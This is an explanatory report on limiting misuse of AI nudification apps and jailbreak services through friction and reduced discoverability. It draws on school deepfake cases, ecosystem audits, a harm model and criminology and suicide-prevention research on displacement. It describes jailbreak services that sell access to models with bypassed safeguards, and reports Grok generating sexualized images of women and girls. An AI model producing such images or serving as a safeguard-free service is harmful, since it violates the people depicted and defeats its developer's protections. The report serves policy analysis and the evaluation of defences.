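# Friction and reduced discoverability as a mitigation for AI misuse

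## What does it mean to make a harmful AI tool harder to find?

Adding friction and reducing discoverability are ways to limit the misuse of an AI tool while the tool itself keeps working. Friction is anything that makes an action take more time, effort, money or skill, or carry more risk. Discoverability is how easily people who don't already know about a tool can come across it. A search engine can rank the tool lower, an app store can remove it, an advertising platform can reject its ads, and a card company can refuse to process its sales. People have long disputed whether such measures reduce harm or only move it elsewhere, and criminologists were already debating this about car locks in the 1970s.

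The modern version of this mitigation most often involves two kinds of AI product. A nudification service is an app, website or bot that turns a photograph of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. The result usually counts as non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning real or synthetic sexual images of a person made or shared without their consent. A jailbreak service sells or gives access to an AI model whose safeguards are bypassed or absent, so it answers requests its developer meant it to refuse.

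A tool similar to the jailbreak service is the uncensored model, a downloadable AI model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak service needs a server, and usually a way to take money, for as long as it runs, while a file on somebody's own computer needs neither. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, make the related point that most controls on a model depend on the developer keeping hold of it, since users with the full model can probably disable them.

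### From a photograph to a shared image

A teenager may have a classmate's photograph but never have heard of a nudification service. Something close to this happened at Issaquah High School, near Seattle. 404 Media's *What Was She Supposed to Report?*, which draws on the police report, describes how students took pictures of around seven underage classmates from Instagram and ran them through a web-based service. One of them told his friends that he had found it on TikTok, then showed them how to use it, step by step, in his phone's browser. The students posted some of the results on Snapchat or showed them around at lunch.

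In a Pennsylvania case, the tool came from a different source, Apple's App Store. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* describes a freshman who spent $250 on a subscription to the app and allegedly used it to make sexual images of five girls in his school.

Both boys had to get past the same few points, and each point is a place where somebody could have put an obstacle.

A teenager who wants to make a deepfake nude first has to learn that a tool exists. Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) and found 24 who admitted making deepfake nudes of someone else. Of those 24, 71% had learned of their tool through social media, 53% through a search engine and 25% through a direct link from another person. Thorn warns that a sample this small gives only a rough indication of the proportions. Still, the results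 suggest that if only a search engine made these tools harder to find, many young people could still find them through social media.

After finding a site, a user still has to get in. For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues walked through 20 popular, easily found sites in July 2024, recording each screen without uploading any photographs. Fourteen sites asked visitors to confirm they were 18 or over, seven on arrival and seven at login, purchase or generation. The other six had no age prompt. Four sites let users generate images without logging in, and twelve accepted a Google account, which saves filling in a form. The age prompts only asked for confirmation, so a 15-year-old could pass them by answering falsely.

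Then he may have to pay. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*, a companion article by Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025), reports prices from six cents, or nothing for a user who watches adverts, and results in as little as 15 seconds. The average price was $0.64. On MrDeepFakes, a large forum that has since closed, people who took commissions charged $87.50 on average for a video. A video takes more work than a still image, so the two prices are not directly comparable, but the gap is more than a hundredfold, which is large enough to allow for that difference. Payment also leaves a record that a parent can find. The Pennsylvania freshman, whose parents had taken his phone away, told a friend that he had admitted to spending the money but not to what it bought.

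The site's servers then produce the picture, and the user decides what to do with it. Of the 24 people in Thorn's data, 65% had shared what they made and 27% said they had not shown it to anyone.

A person looking for a jailbreak service has to find it, get in and perhaps pay in much the same way. The result may be a fraudulent email or malicious code, and the user may start with no particular victim in mind. The categories can overlap. In January 2026 reporters found a Telegram channel, with thousands of members, devoted to getting sexual images out of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

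### Who controls each step

The fullest account of the businesses along this path comes from three researchers at Brown University. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, combined more than a hundred sources, among them journalism, audits, court actions and statutes, into a map of the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images. It has eleven categories in five roles:

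- **Creation:** training datasets, generative AI models, and the interfaces through which people use those models
- **Distribution:** the channels that carry the images
- **Proliferation and discovery:** deepfake creation communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores
- **Infrastructure:** developer platforms, which host models and code, and "critical service providers" such as web hosts, domain name services and sign-in services
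- **Monetization:** payment processors

On this map, a few very large companies appear at nearly every step of the teenager's path. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, which run search engines, asking for action. They sent a second letter, about payments, to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay. Apple and Google run the app stores, and Meta sells the Instagram and Facebook adverts. An audit of 85 nudification sites by the news outlet Indicator, which Ding and colleagues cite, found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them and Google provided sign-in to 53. Google is therefore involved in search, app stores, sign-in and payment.

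Even routes that look independent often depend on the same firms. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that most bots that make nudified images on the messaging app Telegram accept Telegram Stars, a currency that users can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. ISD also found that a fairly small number of connected operators, sharing hosting and branding, often run the websites. Because of this concentration, a restriction can reach further than the number of sites would suggest. But companies that could restrict these tools don't always do so effectively. Meta had made a commitment against the promotion of nudification apps, yet ISD found over 600 identical adverts for such tools aimed at British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025.

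People also find these tools through channels that search engines and app stores don't control. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied six Reddit communities for sexual AI images and found that 1,543 of 17,386 users, or 8.9%, had mentioned at least one commercial nudification app. Those users were also likely to post referral codes, which reward a user for bringing in customers. Reddit could police such posts. On the message board 4chan, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found links to ready-made websites, models, techniques and less visible meeting places. Delisting also can't stop someone from showing friends how it is done, as a boy at Issaquah did.

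American law mostly leaves the ranking, app-store listing and advertising of these tools to company policy. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found only five that explicitly target technology companies, all of which cover either making or posting images. Minnesota added another in May 2026, aimed at nudification services. The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove images within 48 hours of a report, but this duty applies only after someone has made and posted them.

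The map records which connections exist but not how many users follow them, which limits any analysis built on it. Ding and colleagues list the knock-on effects of interventions as a topic for future research.

### What each restriction leaves standing

People often talk about "removing" a tool when they mean quite different things. The restrictions differ most usefully in what survives them.

| Restriction | What changes | What stays |
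|---|---|---|
| Demotion | A search engine or feed ranks the result lower | The result, for anyone who keeps scrolling, and the tool |
| Delisting | A search engine removes the result, or a store removes the app | The tool itself, and every other way of reaching it |
| Advertising ban | A platform refuses paid promotion | The tool, its search results, referral links and word of mouth |
| Blocking | A network stops its users' connections to the site | The site, and access from outside the block |
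| Age or identity check | The service opens only to users who show their age or identity | The full service, for everyone who passes |
| Payment refusal | A payment company stops handling sales | The tool, any free version and other means of payment |
| Takedown | Law enforcement or a supplier closes the service | Rival services, the underlying models and often the operator |

Demotion, delisting and advertising bans make a tool harder to find but have almost no effect on people who already have its address. Blocking, checks and payment refusal add friction for people who have found the tool, including regular customers.

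A milder measure is Reddit's "quarantine", which leaves a community in place but makes visitors click through a warning page to reach it. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) connects this to design friction, the deliberate addition of small difficulties so that people stop and think before acting on habit. An obstacle can therefore prompt people to reconsider, as well as make access take more effort. But a warning page does little to deter someone who came looking for the content behind it.

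A restriction's scope matters as much as its type. On January 9, 2026, after Grok had produced thousands of sexualized images of women and girls, X limited the Grok chatbot on its network to paying subscribers. Journalists soon found that free users could still use the same model through Grok's own website, its mobile app and other parts of X. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the product, since one model can be available through several interfaces and X had restricted only one of them.

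Takedown is the most complete of the seven, and a supplier can sometimes force one without going to court. MrDeepFakes, which had over 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider permanently cut it off and it lost data. Threatening a restriction can also put pressure on a tool's maker to change it for everyone, including people who already have it. In April 2026, NBC News reported that Apple had warned it would remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes.

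### A simple model of harm

The steps above fit into one line of arithmetic:

Harm = N × F × C × D

N is the number of people inclined to act, F the chance that such a person finds a tool, C the chance that someone who has found one succeeds in using it, and D the harm from each use. Demotion and delisting lower F. Logins, checks and payment refusal lower C. Rules about sharing lower D, but not to zero, because making the image is already a violation. Advertising raises F and very likely N, because an advert can give the idea to someone who had never had it. In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger thezvi treats the distinction between things people can get if they seek them out and things they see advertised constantly as the most important one. His main example is American sports betting, where he argues that participation rose sharply once low-friction apps and constant promotion arrived.

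Because the terms multiply, halving one halves the total as long as the others stay constant. They usually won't, because the people who drop out are not a random sample.

Suppose each person inclined to get the image values it at v and faces a total burden c, which includes time, money, bother and fear of getting caught. The person goes ahead if v is greater than c. Adding friction k raises the burden to c + k and stops only those whose v lies between c and c + k. When getting the image costs six cents and takes fifteen seconds, the users include people who barely care, and a small k can remove a lot of them. It hardly affects someone with a strong motive, whose v is far above c. Thorn's respondents gave both weak and strong motives. A 15-year-old boy said "Curiosity basically", an 18-year-old woman had taken a dare, and a 14-year-old boy wanted revenge on people who had bullied him. An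 evening of failed searches would probably stop someone acting on a dare, but it might not stop someone who wants revenge.

Counting users can greatly overstate how much a restriction reduces harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 9,000 casual people each have a 50% chance of finding a tool and, if they find it, a 40% chance of finishing, while 1,000 determined people have a 90% chance of each. That gives 1,800 casual users and 810 determined ones, or 2,610 in all. Search engines and app stores then make the tool harder to find, which lowers the casual group's chance of finding it to 20% and the determined group's to 85%. That leaves 720 casual users and 765 determined ones, a 43% drop in users. But if a determined user does five times as much harm as a casual one, by making more images or spreading them further, total harm falls by only 22%.

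The second catch, as thezvi points out, is that relative friction matters as well as absolute friction. The friction c that a user faces is that of the easiest route still open, so closing the easiest route adds only the gap between it and the next easiest. X's paywall on Grok added almost no friction because the next route was free and came from the same company. To raise c by much, a restriction has to cover most of the easy routes together.

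The model leaves out legitimate users, who face the same obstacles. Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between preventing misuse and preserving legitimate use the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Adding obstacles looks far easier to justify for a site that exists only to make fake nude images of people than for a general image editor.

### Two predictions about where the harm goes

All of this assumes that people who give up on one tool do not make their images another way. Many criminologists once assumed the opposite. The British criminologist Ronald Clarke, who spent his career defending physical obstacles to crime, described this conventional view in *Situational crime prevention* (Clarke, 1980). It held that such obstacles only suppress an impulse, which will come out on some other occasion and perhaps in a more harmful form. Harm that moves to another place, tool, time or method because one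 route has closed is called displacement.

Decades later, Clarke framed the dispute as a question of whether opportunity helps cause crime or only determines when and where it happens. If it helps cause crime, reducing opportunity should lower crime overall; otherwise, it just moves crime to another time or place.

Clarke's early evidence pointed both ways. When England required steering-column locks on new cars only, thieves moved to older cars without them. Germany required the locks on all cars, old and new, and car theft fell at once and stayed down. Clarke saw no conflict between these results, and the cost model is consistent with both, because England left thieves an easy alternative and Germany did not. Two countries make a thin comparison, however, and AI tools differ from cars in ways that favor displacement. Switching to another tool may take only one more search, and the tools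 themselves can move to other sites. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models depicting real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another platform, Hugging Face. The re-uploads don't show whether as many people went on to use the models.

For nudification and jailbreak services, the two accounts predict different changes in total harm. If demand is fixed, a restriction that removes 100 uses of one tool should produce about 100 elsewhere, and total harm should stay about the same. It could rise if a curious teenager who would have used a clumsy app ends up in a forum where experienced members teach newcomers. If much of the demand depends on opportunity, fewer than 100 uses should reappear, and the shortfall should be largest among casual users and where restrictions cover most of the easy routes. Harm might also fall at tools that nobody restricted, which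 criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Both accounts could easily be partly right, since determined users may switch tools while curious ones give up. Both predict fewer visits to the restricted tool, so a drop in those visits isn't evidence for one over the other.

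## How can a real reduction be told apart from a shift elsewhere?

A drop in visits to a restricted tool could mean that harm has fallen or that it has moved elsewhere. To tell which, a researcher has to check where the harm might have gone and estimate what would have happened without the restriction. Criminologists have worked on both problems for about fifty years, and their methods transfer to AI tools more easily than their results do.

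### Where displaced harm can go

*Defining Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes five forms of displacement, all of which could follow when a nudification app disappears from the app store. A boy who used the app might go to a website instead, which is a change of place, or wait for the app to return under another name, which is a change of time. He might change his method, a shift suicide researchers call method substitution, by learning to run an image model on his own computer. He might pick a different target if the tools still available to him work only with certain photographs. Or he might give up on fake nudes and spread rumors about the girl he was targeting, which is a change of offense.

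Some lists of displacement types include a change of offender, as when police arrest a drug dealer and someone else takes over the corner. The Center calls this "replacement" because it reserves "displacement" for changes the same offender makes to keep offending. Replacement also matters for nudification services, because a new operator can take on a closed site's customers.

Displaced harm can be smaller or larger than the harm it replaces. In the Center's example, a project prevents 100 crimes in one area and adds 50 in another, for a net reduction of 50. Criminologists call displacement "benign" when the new pattern does less harm than the old one and "malign" when it does more, for instance because offenders turn to more serious crimes or more vulnerable victims.

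*The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives two explanations for the opposite result, a diffusion of benefits. Offenders often don't know how far a measure extends, so they overestimate their risk nearby. Some also decide that the remaining opportunities are no longer worth the effort. A user who hears that Apple has removed a batch of nudification apps might assume that the websites have gone too, and not look for them.

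### Why a fall at the restricted tool proves little

Suppose visits to a nudification site drop by 40% in the month after a search engine demotes it. The visitors may have gone to a rival site, or the school holidays may have started. The drop may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high reading to be followed by a more ordinary one even without any intervention. Companies tend to act when a tool is most notorious, often just after news coverage has sent curious people to it, and that traffic would have faded anyway.

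Traffic figures can also understate a restriction's effect. If a market is growing by half each year, a site whose traffic stays flat for a year after a restriction may have lost a third of the visitors it would otherwise have had.

### What to count

The outcomes easiest for outsiders to measure are furthest from the harm. The table lists outcomes from furthest to closest.

| Outcome | How it can mislead | Can outsiders measure it for AI tools? |
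|---|---|---|
| Search rank | Visitors may come from social media or friends | Yes, by running searches |
| Visits | Many visitors never make an image, and a site can change its address | Roughly, for websites |
| Downloads | People abandon apps, while one model file can pass through many hands | Roughly, for app stores and some model hosts |
| Images made | A few heavy users can account for most of them | Rarely, because only the operator has the count |
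| People victimized | Many victims never find out, and publicity can raise reporting | Rarely, and mostly through surveys and hotlines |

When a model runs on somebody's own computer, there isn't even an operator's count of images. The bottom of the table also has a gap for jailbreak services, because a person who falls for a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether an AI model wrote it.

Surveys could fill part of the gap for nudification, but they would have to be very large. Only 2% of Thorn's respondents admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else. If a restriction cut that share by a fifth, to 1.6%, a researcher would need about 17,000 respondents before the restriction and another 17,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, by the standard formula. A smaller survey would be more likely to miss the drop, so a finding of no change would be weak evidence that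 the restriction had no effect.

Most evaluations of these image tools will have to rely on visits and downloads. Those figures are still useful if the researcher also collects them for the substitutes and has some reason to think that the number of images made per visit has stayed the same. That number may rise after a restriction, because the determined users who stay may make more images each than the casual users who left.

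### Estimating what would have happened

Three designs are common for estimating the counterfactual when nobody can run a randomized experiment.

**Interrupted time series** uses the restricted tool's own past. The researcher counts the outcome every week or month for a long stretch, fits the trend before the restriction, extends that trend forward, and compares it with what actually happened. In its simplest form the model is:

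Y = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

Here Y is the count in month t, a is the starting level and b is the monthly trend before the restriction. T is the month of the restriction, and D is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The two numbers of interest are c, the immediate jump or drop, and d, the change in slope afterwards. A large drop followed by a steeper climb could mean that users took a few months to regain access.

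The design fails if something else changed at about the same time, as often happens with AI tools. For example, a better image model may come out, a new law may take effect, or a scandal may both prompt the restriction and affect traffic.

**Difference-in-differences** adds a comparison group that the restriction did not affect, and subtracts that group's change from the restricted group's change over the same period. If the number of victims falls by 300 in a country that restricts nudification apps and by 100 in a similar country that doesn't, the estimated effect is 200 fewer victims. A worldwide scandal or a new model distorts this estimate less than it would a simple before-and-after comparison, because it should affect both countries.

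Comparing a restricted group with an unrestricted one assumes that the two would have moved in parallel without the restriction. It also assumes that the restriction doesn't affect the comparison group, which causes more trouble in the study of displacement. For example, if two rival apps have 1,000 users each, and a store delists one of them, 400 of its users might move to the other. Total use has not changed. But a researcher who uses the second app as the comparison will subtract its change (+400) from the first app's change (−400) and report that the restriction reduced use by 800 users. The more of the departing users move to the second app, the larger the reported reduction.

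Researchers use **synthetic control** when no single comparison is close enough. From a pool of places or sites that faced no restriction, they build a weighted blend, perhaps 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third, whose history best matches the restricted one before the restriction. What happens to the blend afterwards is their estimate of what would have happened without the restriction. They then repeat the exercise for each member of the pool, as if it had been the restricted one, and check whether the real gap is unusually large or could be chance. Researchers have also applied this design to deepfake forums.

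Synthetic control assumes that a weighted average of comparison sites that matched the affected site in the past would have kept matching it without the intervention. That is hard to justify when the history is short, because a flexible average can fit a few months by luck. The usual version of the method also can't reproduce a site bigger than every site in the pool, because an average never exceeds its largest member. Users displaced to sites in the pool can also distort the result, as they can with a single comparison site.

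Each of these designs measures change only in the data series the researcher includes. Detecting displacement requires also analyzing the places where misuse is likely to move, or the total across all of them.

### How much of the gain survives

In 2003 the British crime researchers Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed a simple way of putting the gain and the leak into one figure, the weighted displacement quotient. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, gives the formula:

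WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the number of crimes in the target area, where the intervention took place. B is the number in the displacement area, where crime would most likely move, and C is the number in a comparison area that neither the intervention nor any displaced crime should reach. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the intervention. Dividing by C removes the general trend. The denominator is the success measure, which is negative when the target area has improved relative to the comparison area. The numerator is the displacement measure, which is positive when the displacement area has got worse.

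In an invented example, a country makes app stores delist nudification apps, and a large yearly survey counts victims by the kind of tool used. Victims of the delisted apps (A) fall from 800 to 480, while victims of websites and messaging bots (B) rise from 400 to 550. In a neighboring country with no such rule (C), the total across all tools rises from 1,000 to 1,100.

- Success measure: 480/1,100 − 800/1,000 = 0.436 − 0.800 = −0.364
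- Displacement measure: 550/1,100 − 400/1,000 = 0.500 − 0.400 = 0.100
- WDQ: 0.100 ÷ −0.364 = −0.275

A value between 0 and −1 means that some harm moved elsewhere, but less than the restriction prevented. A value below −1 means that more harm moved than the restriction prevented. A positive value means that the benefits spread to the displacement area, and a value above 1 means that they were larger there than in the target area.

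The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* also gives a "total net effect", which expresses the result as a number of people. If victims of the delisted apps had grown by 10%, like victims next door, there would have been 880. There were 480, so the restriction spared 400. At the same growth rate, victims of websites and bots would have reached 440, but they reached 550, which is 110 more. The net reduction is therefore 290 victims, or 72.5% of the 400, and this percentage equals 1 plus the quotient. The raw counts show 320 fewer victims of the apps and 150 more victims of websites and bots, which would give a net reduction of only 170.

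The quotient makes sense only when the success measure is clearly negative. If the restriction did nothing, the denominator is close to zero, and the result can be very large or have the wrong sign. The quotient also doesn't show how much of the result is due to chance, and Cahill stresses that it is descriptive. She used it on five public housing sites that were being rebuilt in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., looking for displaced crime in one ring reaching 1,000 feet from each site and another reaching 2,000 feet. In Washington, the quotients agreed across areas and periods and pointed to a diffusion of benefits. In Milwaukee, they were mixed, and some pointed to displacement.

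With AI tools, choosing B is the hardest part. If models running on home computers accounted for another 110 victims in the example, and neither count included those victims, the true reduction would be 180 victims, but the quotient would not change.

### What crime researchers found

The broadest count, Guerette and Bowers's *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime instead of the offender. Across 574 checks in those evaluations, displacement (crime shifting elsewhere) appeared in 26% and diffusion (benefits spreading beyond the target) in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare sizes, any displacement from place to place tended to be smaller than the gain from the intervention.

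The breakdown published by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which adds up to 572 checks, is less reassuring than the headline.

| Kind of shift | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offense | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

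Diffusion was more common than displacement only when researchers checked for changes of place. Across the other four kinds of change combined, they found displacement in 84 of 300 checks (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). A user who leaves an app for a downloaded model has changed method, and only 49 checks looked for changes of method. Still, most checks of every kind found no displacement. The percentages are rough because the reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* recommends using them as a general guide.

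Most of those evaluations treated displacement as a secondary question. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010), in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, describe what was, as far as they knew, the first study to make it the main question. They chose two areas of Jersey City, New Jersey, one with a drug market and violent crime and one with street prostitution. Crime in the surrounding blocks was high enough to detect a fall and low enough to detect a rise. The police then concentrated on a small target zone in each area. In the drug area, a nine-officer narcotics team took over streets that two officers had covered. In the prostitution area, police ran seven undercover operations against buyers of sex, fenced off some woodland and worked with groups offering drug treatment. Officers had instructions to keep the extra policing out of two rings of nearby blocks, where trained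 observers watched for displaced activity.

Over more than 6,000 observations of 20 minutes each, the observers saw prostitution in the target zone fall by almost 70% in the first month and drug activity by 55%. Prostitution also fell in the surrounding blocks, by 38% to 64% after adjustment for citywide trends, depending on the ring and the period, and most of those declines were statistically significant. Drug activity there fell by 33% to 80% after the same adjustment, but there had been so little of it to begin with that none of the drops was significant at the usual 5% level.

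Interviews with 98 people arrested in the target zones help explain why so few moved. Only three of those selling sex and six of the drug arrestees reported moving elsewhere. Most lived nearby and felt safer where people knew them. Drug sellers also feared the dealers who already controlled other corners. One said, "That's how people get themselves killed." Changing methods was more common than moving, and some of those selling sex began arranging meetings with clients in advance to stay off the street.

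The study had no separate comparison sites, so its adjustment depends on citywide emergency calls being a fair guide to the trend. The policing also differed in an important way from delisting by an app store or search engine, which leaves every user free to go elsewhere. The Jersey City police arrested people, some of whom had probably also been offending in the surrounding blocks, and those arrests alone would have lowered crime there.

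Later work pools the results of many such operations. In hot spots policing, officers concentrate on the few small places where crime clusters. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, gathered 65 studies with 78 tests, 62 of which reported noteworthy reductions in crime. Only 46 of the tests measured displacement or diffusion, and on the whole those leaned towards diffusion rather than displacement. The review described the average effect on crime as small. Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime*, argued that the usual statistic, which expresses effects in standard deviations, misleads when the unit of study is a place. Using crime rates instead, they put the average reduction at 16%.

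A more recent meta-analysis, *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (2024), covers 56 studies and 59 tests of policing aimed at disorder, such as public drinking or derelict buildings. It too reports a significant overall reduction in crime that extends to surrounding areas. Programs that worked with residents to change local conditions had the strongest effects.

Some results are worse than these averages. In a large experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, which Braga and colleagues include, intensive patrols increased property crime elsewhere by more than they reduced it on the patrolled streets. Foot patrols in Philadelphia also displaced some violence to nearby blocks, but by less than the reduction on the patrolled beats, where violence fell 23%.

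### Harm that moves out of sight

Nearly all of these studies looked for displaced crime within a few blocks and a few months. An offender who moved across town or waited a year would have counted as a success. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concedes that its figures may be too low for this reason, and it lists a move into internet fraud among the shifts a study could miss. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* adds that conventional evaluations are poor at detecting even nearby displacement, partly because researchers design them to show the main effect as clearly as possible. Twenty displaced burglaries are hard to see in a district that already has a thousand. The Jersey City study could also have missed delayed crime, because its observers made only one or two further rounds after the police operations ended.

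Criminologists reply that displacement should be strongest near the original location. Offenders prefer streets, targets and techniques they know, because unfamiliar ones take more effort and carry more risk, so they are less likely to move somewhere the further away it is. Criminologists call this familiarity decay. If crime doesn't rise in the nearest blocks, a large rise further away is unlikely, and in Jersey City crime fell in the nearest blocks.

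Studies of larger areas offer a partial check, because crimes that move a few streets away are still counted. *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime*, another meta-analysis, found a 9% decline with one statistical method and 6% with another, though only the first was statistically significant. It found no significant evidence of displacement. Some of the gap between these estimates and the 16% decline for hot spots could be local displacement, but spreading patrols thinly over a large area would also explain it.

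The reply is fairly convincing for street crime. It is weaker for AI tools, because distance doesn't matter online and a website's operator welcomes newcomers, whereas a rival drug dealer would threaten them. Still, most users are more likely to switch to something familiar or easy to find, such as the next search result, an app a friend mentions or a sister site from the same operator, than to a downloaded model that takes an evening to set up. Researchers can therefore check the easy substitutes first. If use of these hasn't increased, most casual users have probably given up.

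The same test is much less informative about determined users, who may already know about the harder routes and have the patience to learn them. There are too few of them to show up in a large site's traffic figures, and work they do entirely on their own computers produces no traffic.

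## When access to a suicide method is restricted, do people turn to another?

Suicide researchers can detect displacement more easily than people who study AI tools, because countries with good records count suicides by every method. If people who lose access to one method turn to another, the extra deaths should appear under other methods in the same statistics. Researchers have used such records for decades to study means restriction, which aims to prevent suicide by limiting physical access to a lethal method.

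### Why an obstacle can prevent a death

Suicidal crises are often short. An obstacle may give the person time to reconsider, or give someone else time to step in. The best-known evidence is a 1978 study by Richard Seiden, which followed up 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. An average of 26 years later, 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

Seiden's result contradicts the idea that someone who is set on suicide will always find another way. It is weaker evidence about barriers, because everyone in the study had met another person who got them off the bridge and may have led them to treatment, whereas someone who finds a barrier may meet nobody. The people who were stopped may also have been less certain than those who jumped before help came.

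Many people also have a particular method or place in mind. *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers* (Shin, Pirkis and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews with 63 people who had planned to go to the Golden Gate Bridge. Their main reasons for choosing it included easy access and the location itself. But a preference may not last from one crisis to the next. *The risk of death after hospitalisation following intentional self‐poisoning* followed 48,951 people in New South Wales, Australia, who had survived deliberate self-poisoning. By the end of 2018, 644 of them (1.3%) had died by suicide, most of them (415) by a method other than poisoning.

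Someone who switches methods may still survive, because methods differ greatly in how often they kill. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* (Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2014) reports that among poisons alone, the share of people who die ranges from under 1% to over 20%. Restricting the most lethal methods can save lives even if just as many people attempt suicide.

### How good the evidence is

The widest survey of this research is *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an umbrella review of 20 systematic reviews that together cover 179 separate studies from 32 countries. It concluded that several kinds of restriction work, with the strongest results for barriers at jumping sites and bans on highly hazardous pesticides. Fourteen of the reviews looked for shifts to other places or methods.

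Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality. A review gets that rating for two or more critical weaknesses. These reviews usually had no protocol registered in advance and did not list why each rejected study was left out. Several came out before researchers commonly registered protocols, so the rating partly reflects older reporting habits. Steeg and colleagues did not themselves grade the 179 studies that the reviews cover. Most of those studies compare deaths before and after a change, and many lack a good estimate of what would have happened without it.

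The reviews also overlap. Ten of them cover barriers at jumping sites, but together they draw on only 22 studies, which repeatedly examine the same few bridges. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations would be.

### Counting the deaths that moved

*The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) provides the best-known estimate of displacement between jumping sites. It pooled nine studies of barriers, safety nets and road closures. Suicides at the restricted sites fell by 86%, while suicides by jumping at other sites in the same cities rose by 44%. These percentages are changes from different baselines, so they don't mean that about half of the reduction was offset by deaths at other sites.

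The table uses deaths from the studies that counted both kinds of site. A study-year is one year of observation in one study. The first row is the total minus deaths at other sites.

| Suicides by jumping per study-year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted sites | 3.4 | 0.5 | −2.9 |
| Other sites in the same cities | 2.8 | 3.6 | +0.8 |
| All sites | 6.2 | 4.1 | −2.1 |

In these raw counts, deaths fell by 2.9 a year at the restricted sites and rose by 0.8 a year at other sites, so the rise offset a little over a quarter of the reduction. The raw rise at other sites is only 29%, while the 44% comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between the studies. Under that model, there were about 3.0 fewer deaths a year at the restricted sites and 1.2 more elsewhere, so about 40% of the reduction was offset. Suicides by jumping fell by 28% overall, which matches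 the net figure that Pirkis and colleagues report.

Another meta-analysis, by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), pooled seven studies and estimated a 46% rise in suicides at other sites, almost the same as the 44% in Pirkis and colleagues' analysis. The rate ratio, which is the rate afterwards divided by the rate before, was 1.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 2.54. That interval includes 1, meaning no change, while the one in Pirkis and colleagues' analysis does not. Steeg and colleagues report that NICE found "no significant increase", which is less reassuring than it sounds given the size of the estimated rise.

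An interval from 0.84 to 2.54 runs from a 16% fall in deaths at other sites to a 154% rise. If those sites started with 2.8 deaths a year, as in the table, the low end would mean 0.4 fewer deaths a year, the best estimate 1.3 more, and the high end 4.3 more. The high end is greater than the 2.9 deaths a year that the restrictions removed, so NICE's result is compatible with complete displacement. It is also compatible with a diffusion of benefits, in which deaths fall at other sites too.

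Newer evidence has moved the best estimate of displacement to other sites close to zero. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) found 17 studies that had counted deaths at other sites. When physical restriction was the only measure, suicides at the restricted sites fell by 91%. At nearby sites of the same type, usually within 10 kilometers, the rate ratio was 0.99 (interval 0.72 to 1.38), where 1 means no change. *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention*, an Australian analysis, estimated a ratio of 1.01 for nearby sites (interval 0.85 to 1.20).

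Too and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2013 estimate, explain that the earlier 44% rise came mainly from one study of a viaduct in Toronto. When the Toronto researchers added more years of data, the increase at other sites disappeared. The short follow-up had coincided with heavy media coverage of the viaduct, while the longer one also included years with less coverage.

Some suicides could still have been displaced to sites further away. For sites of a different or unspecified type, Too and colleagues' ratio was 1.19 (interval 0.90 to 1.58). Far more people died at these sites than at nearby bridges, so even a small percentage increase would mean many deaths. Counting suicides by the restricted method across all sites avoids this problem, and that total fell by 23% (interval 8% to 35%). Too and colleagues could not adjust the total for population or existing trends, but it is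 better evidence against complete displacement than any of the separate figures for other sites.

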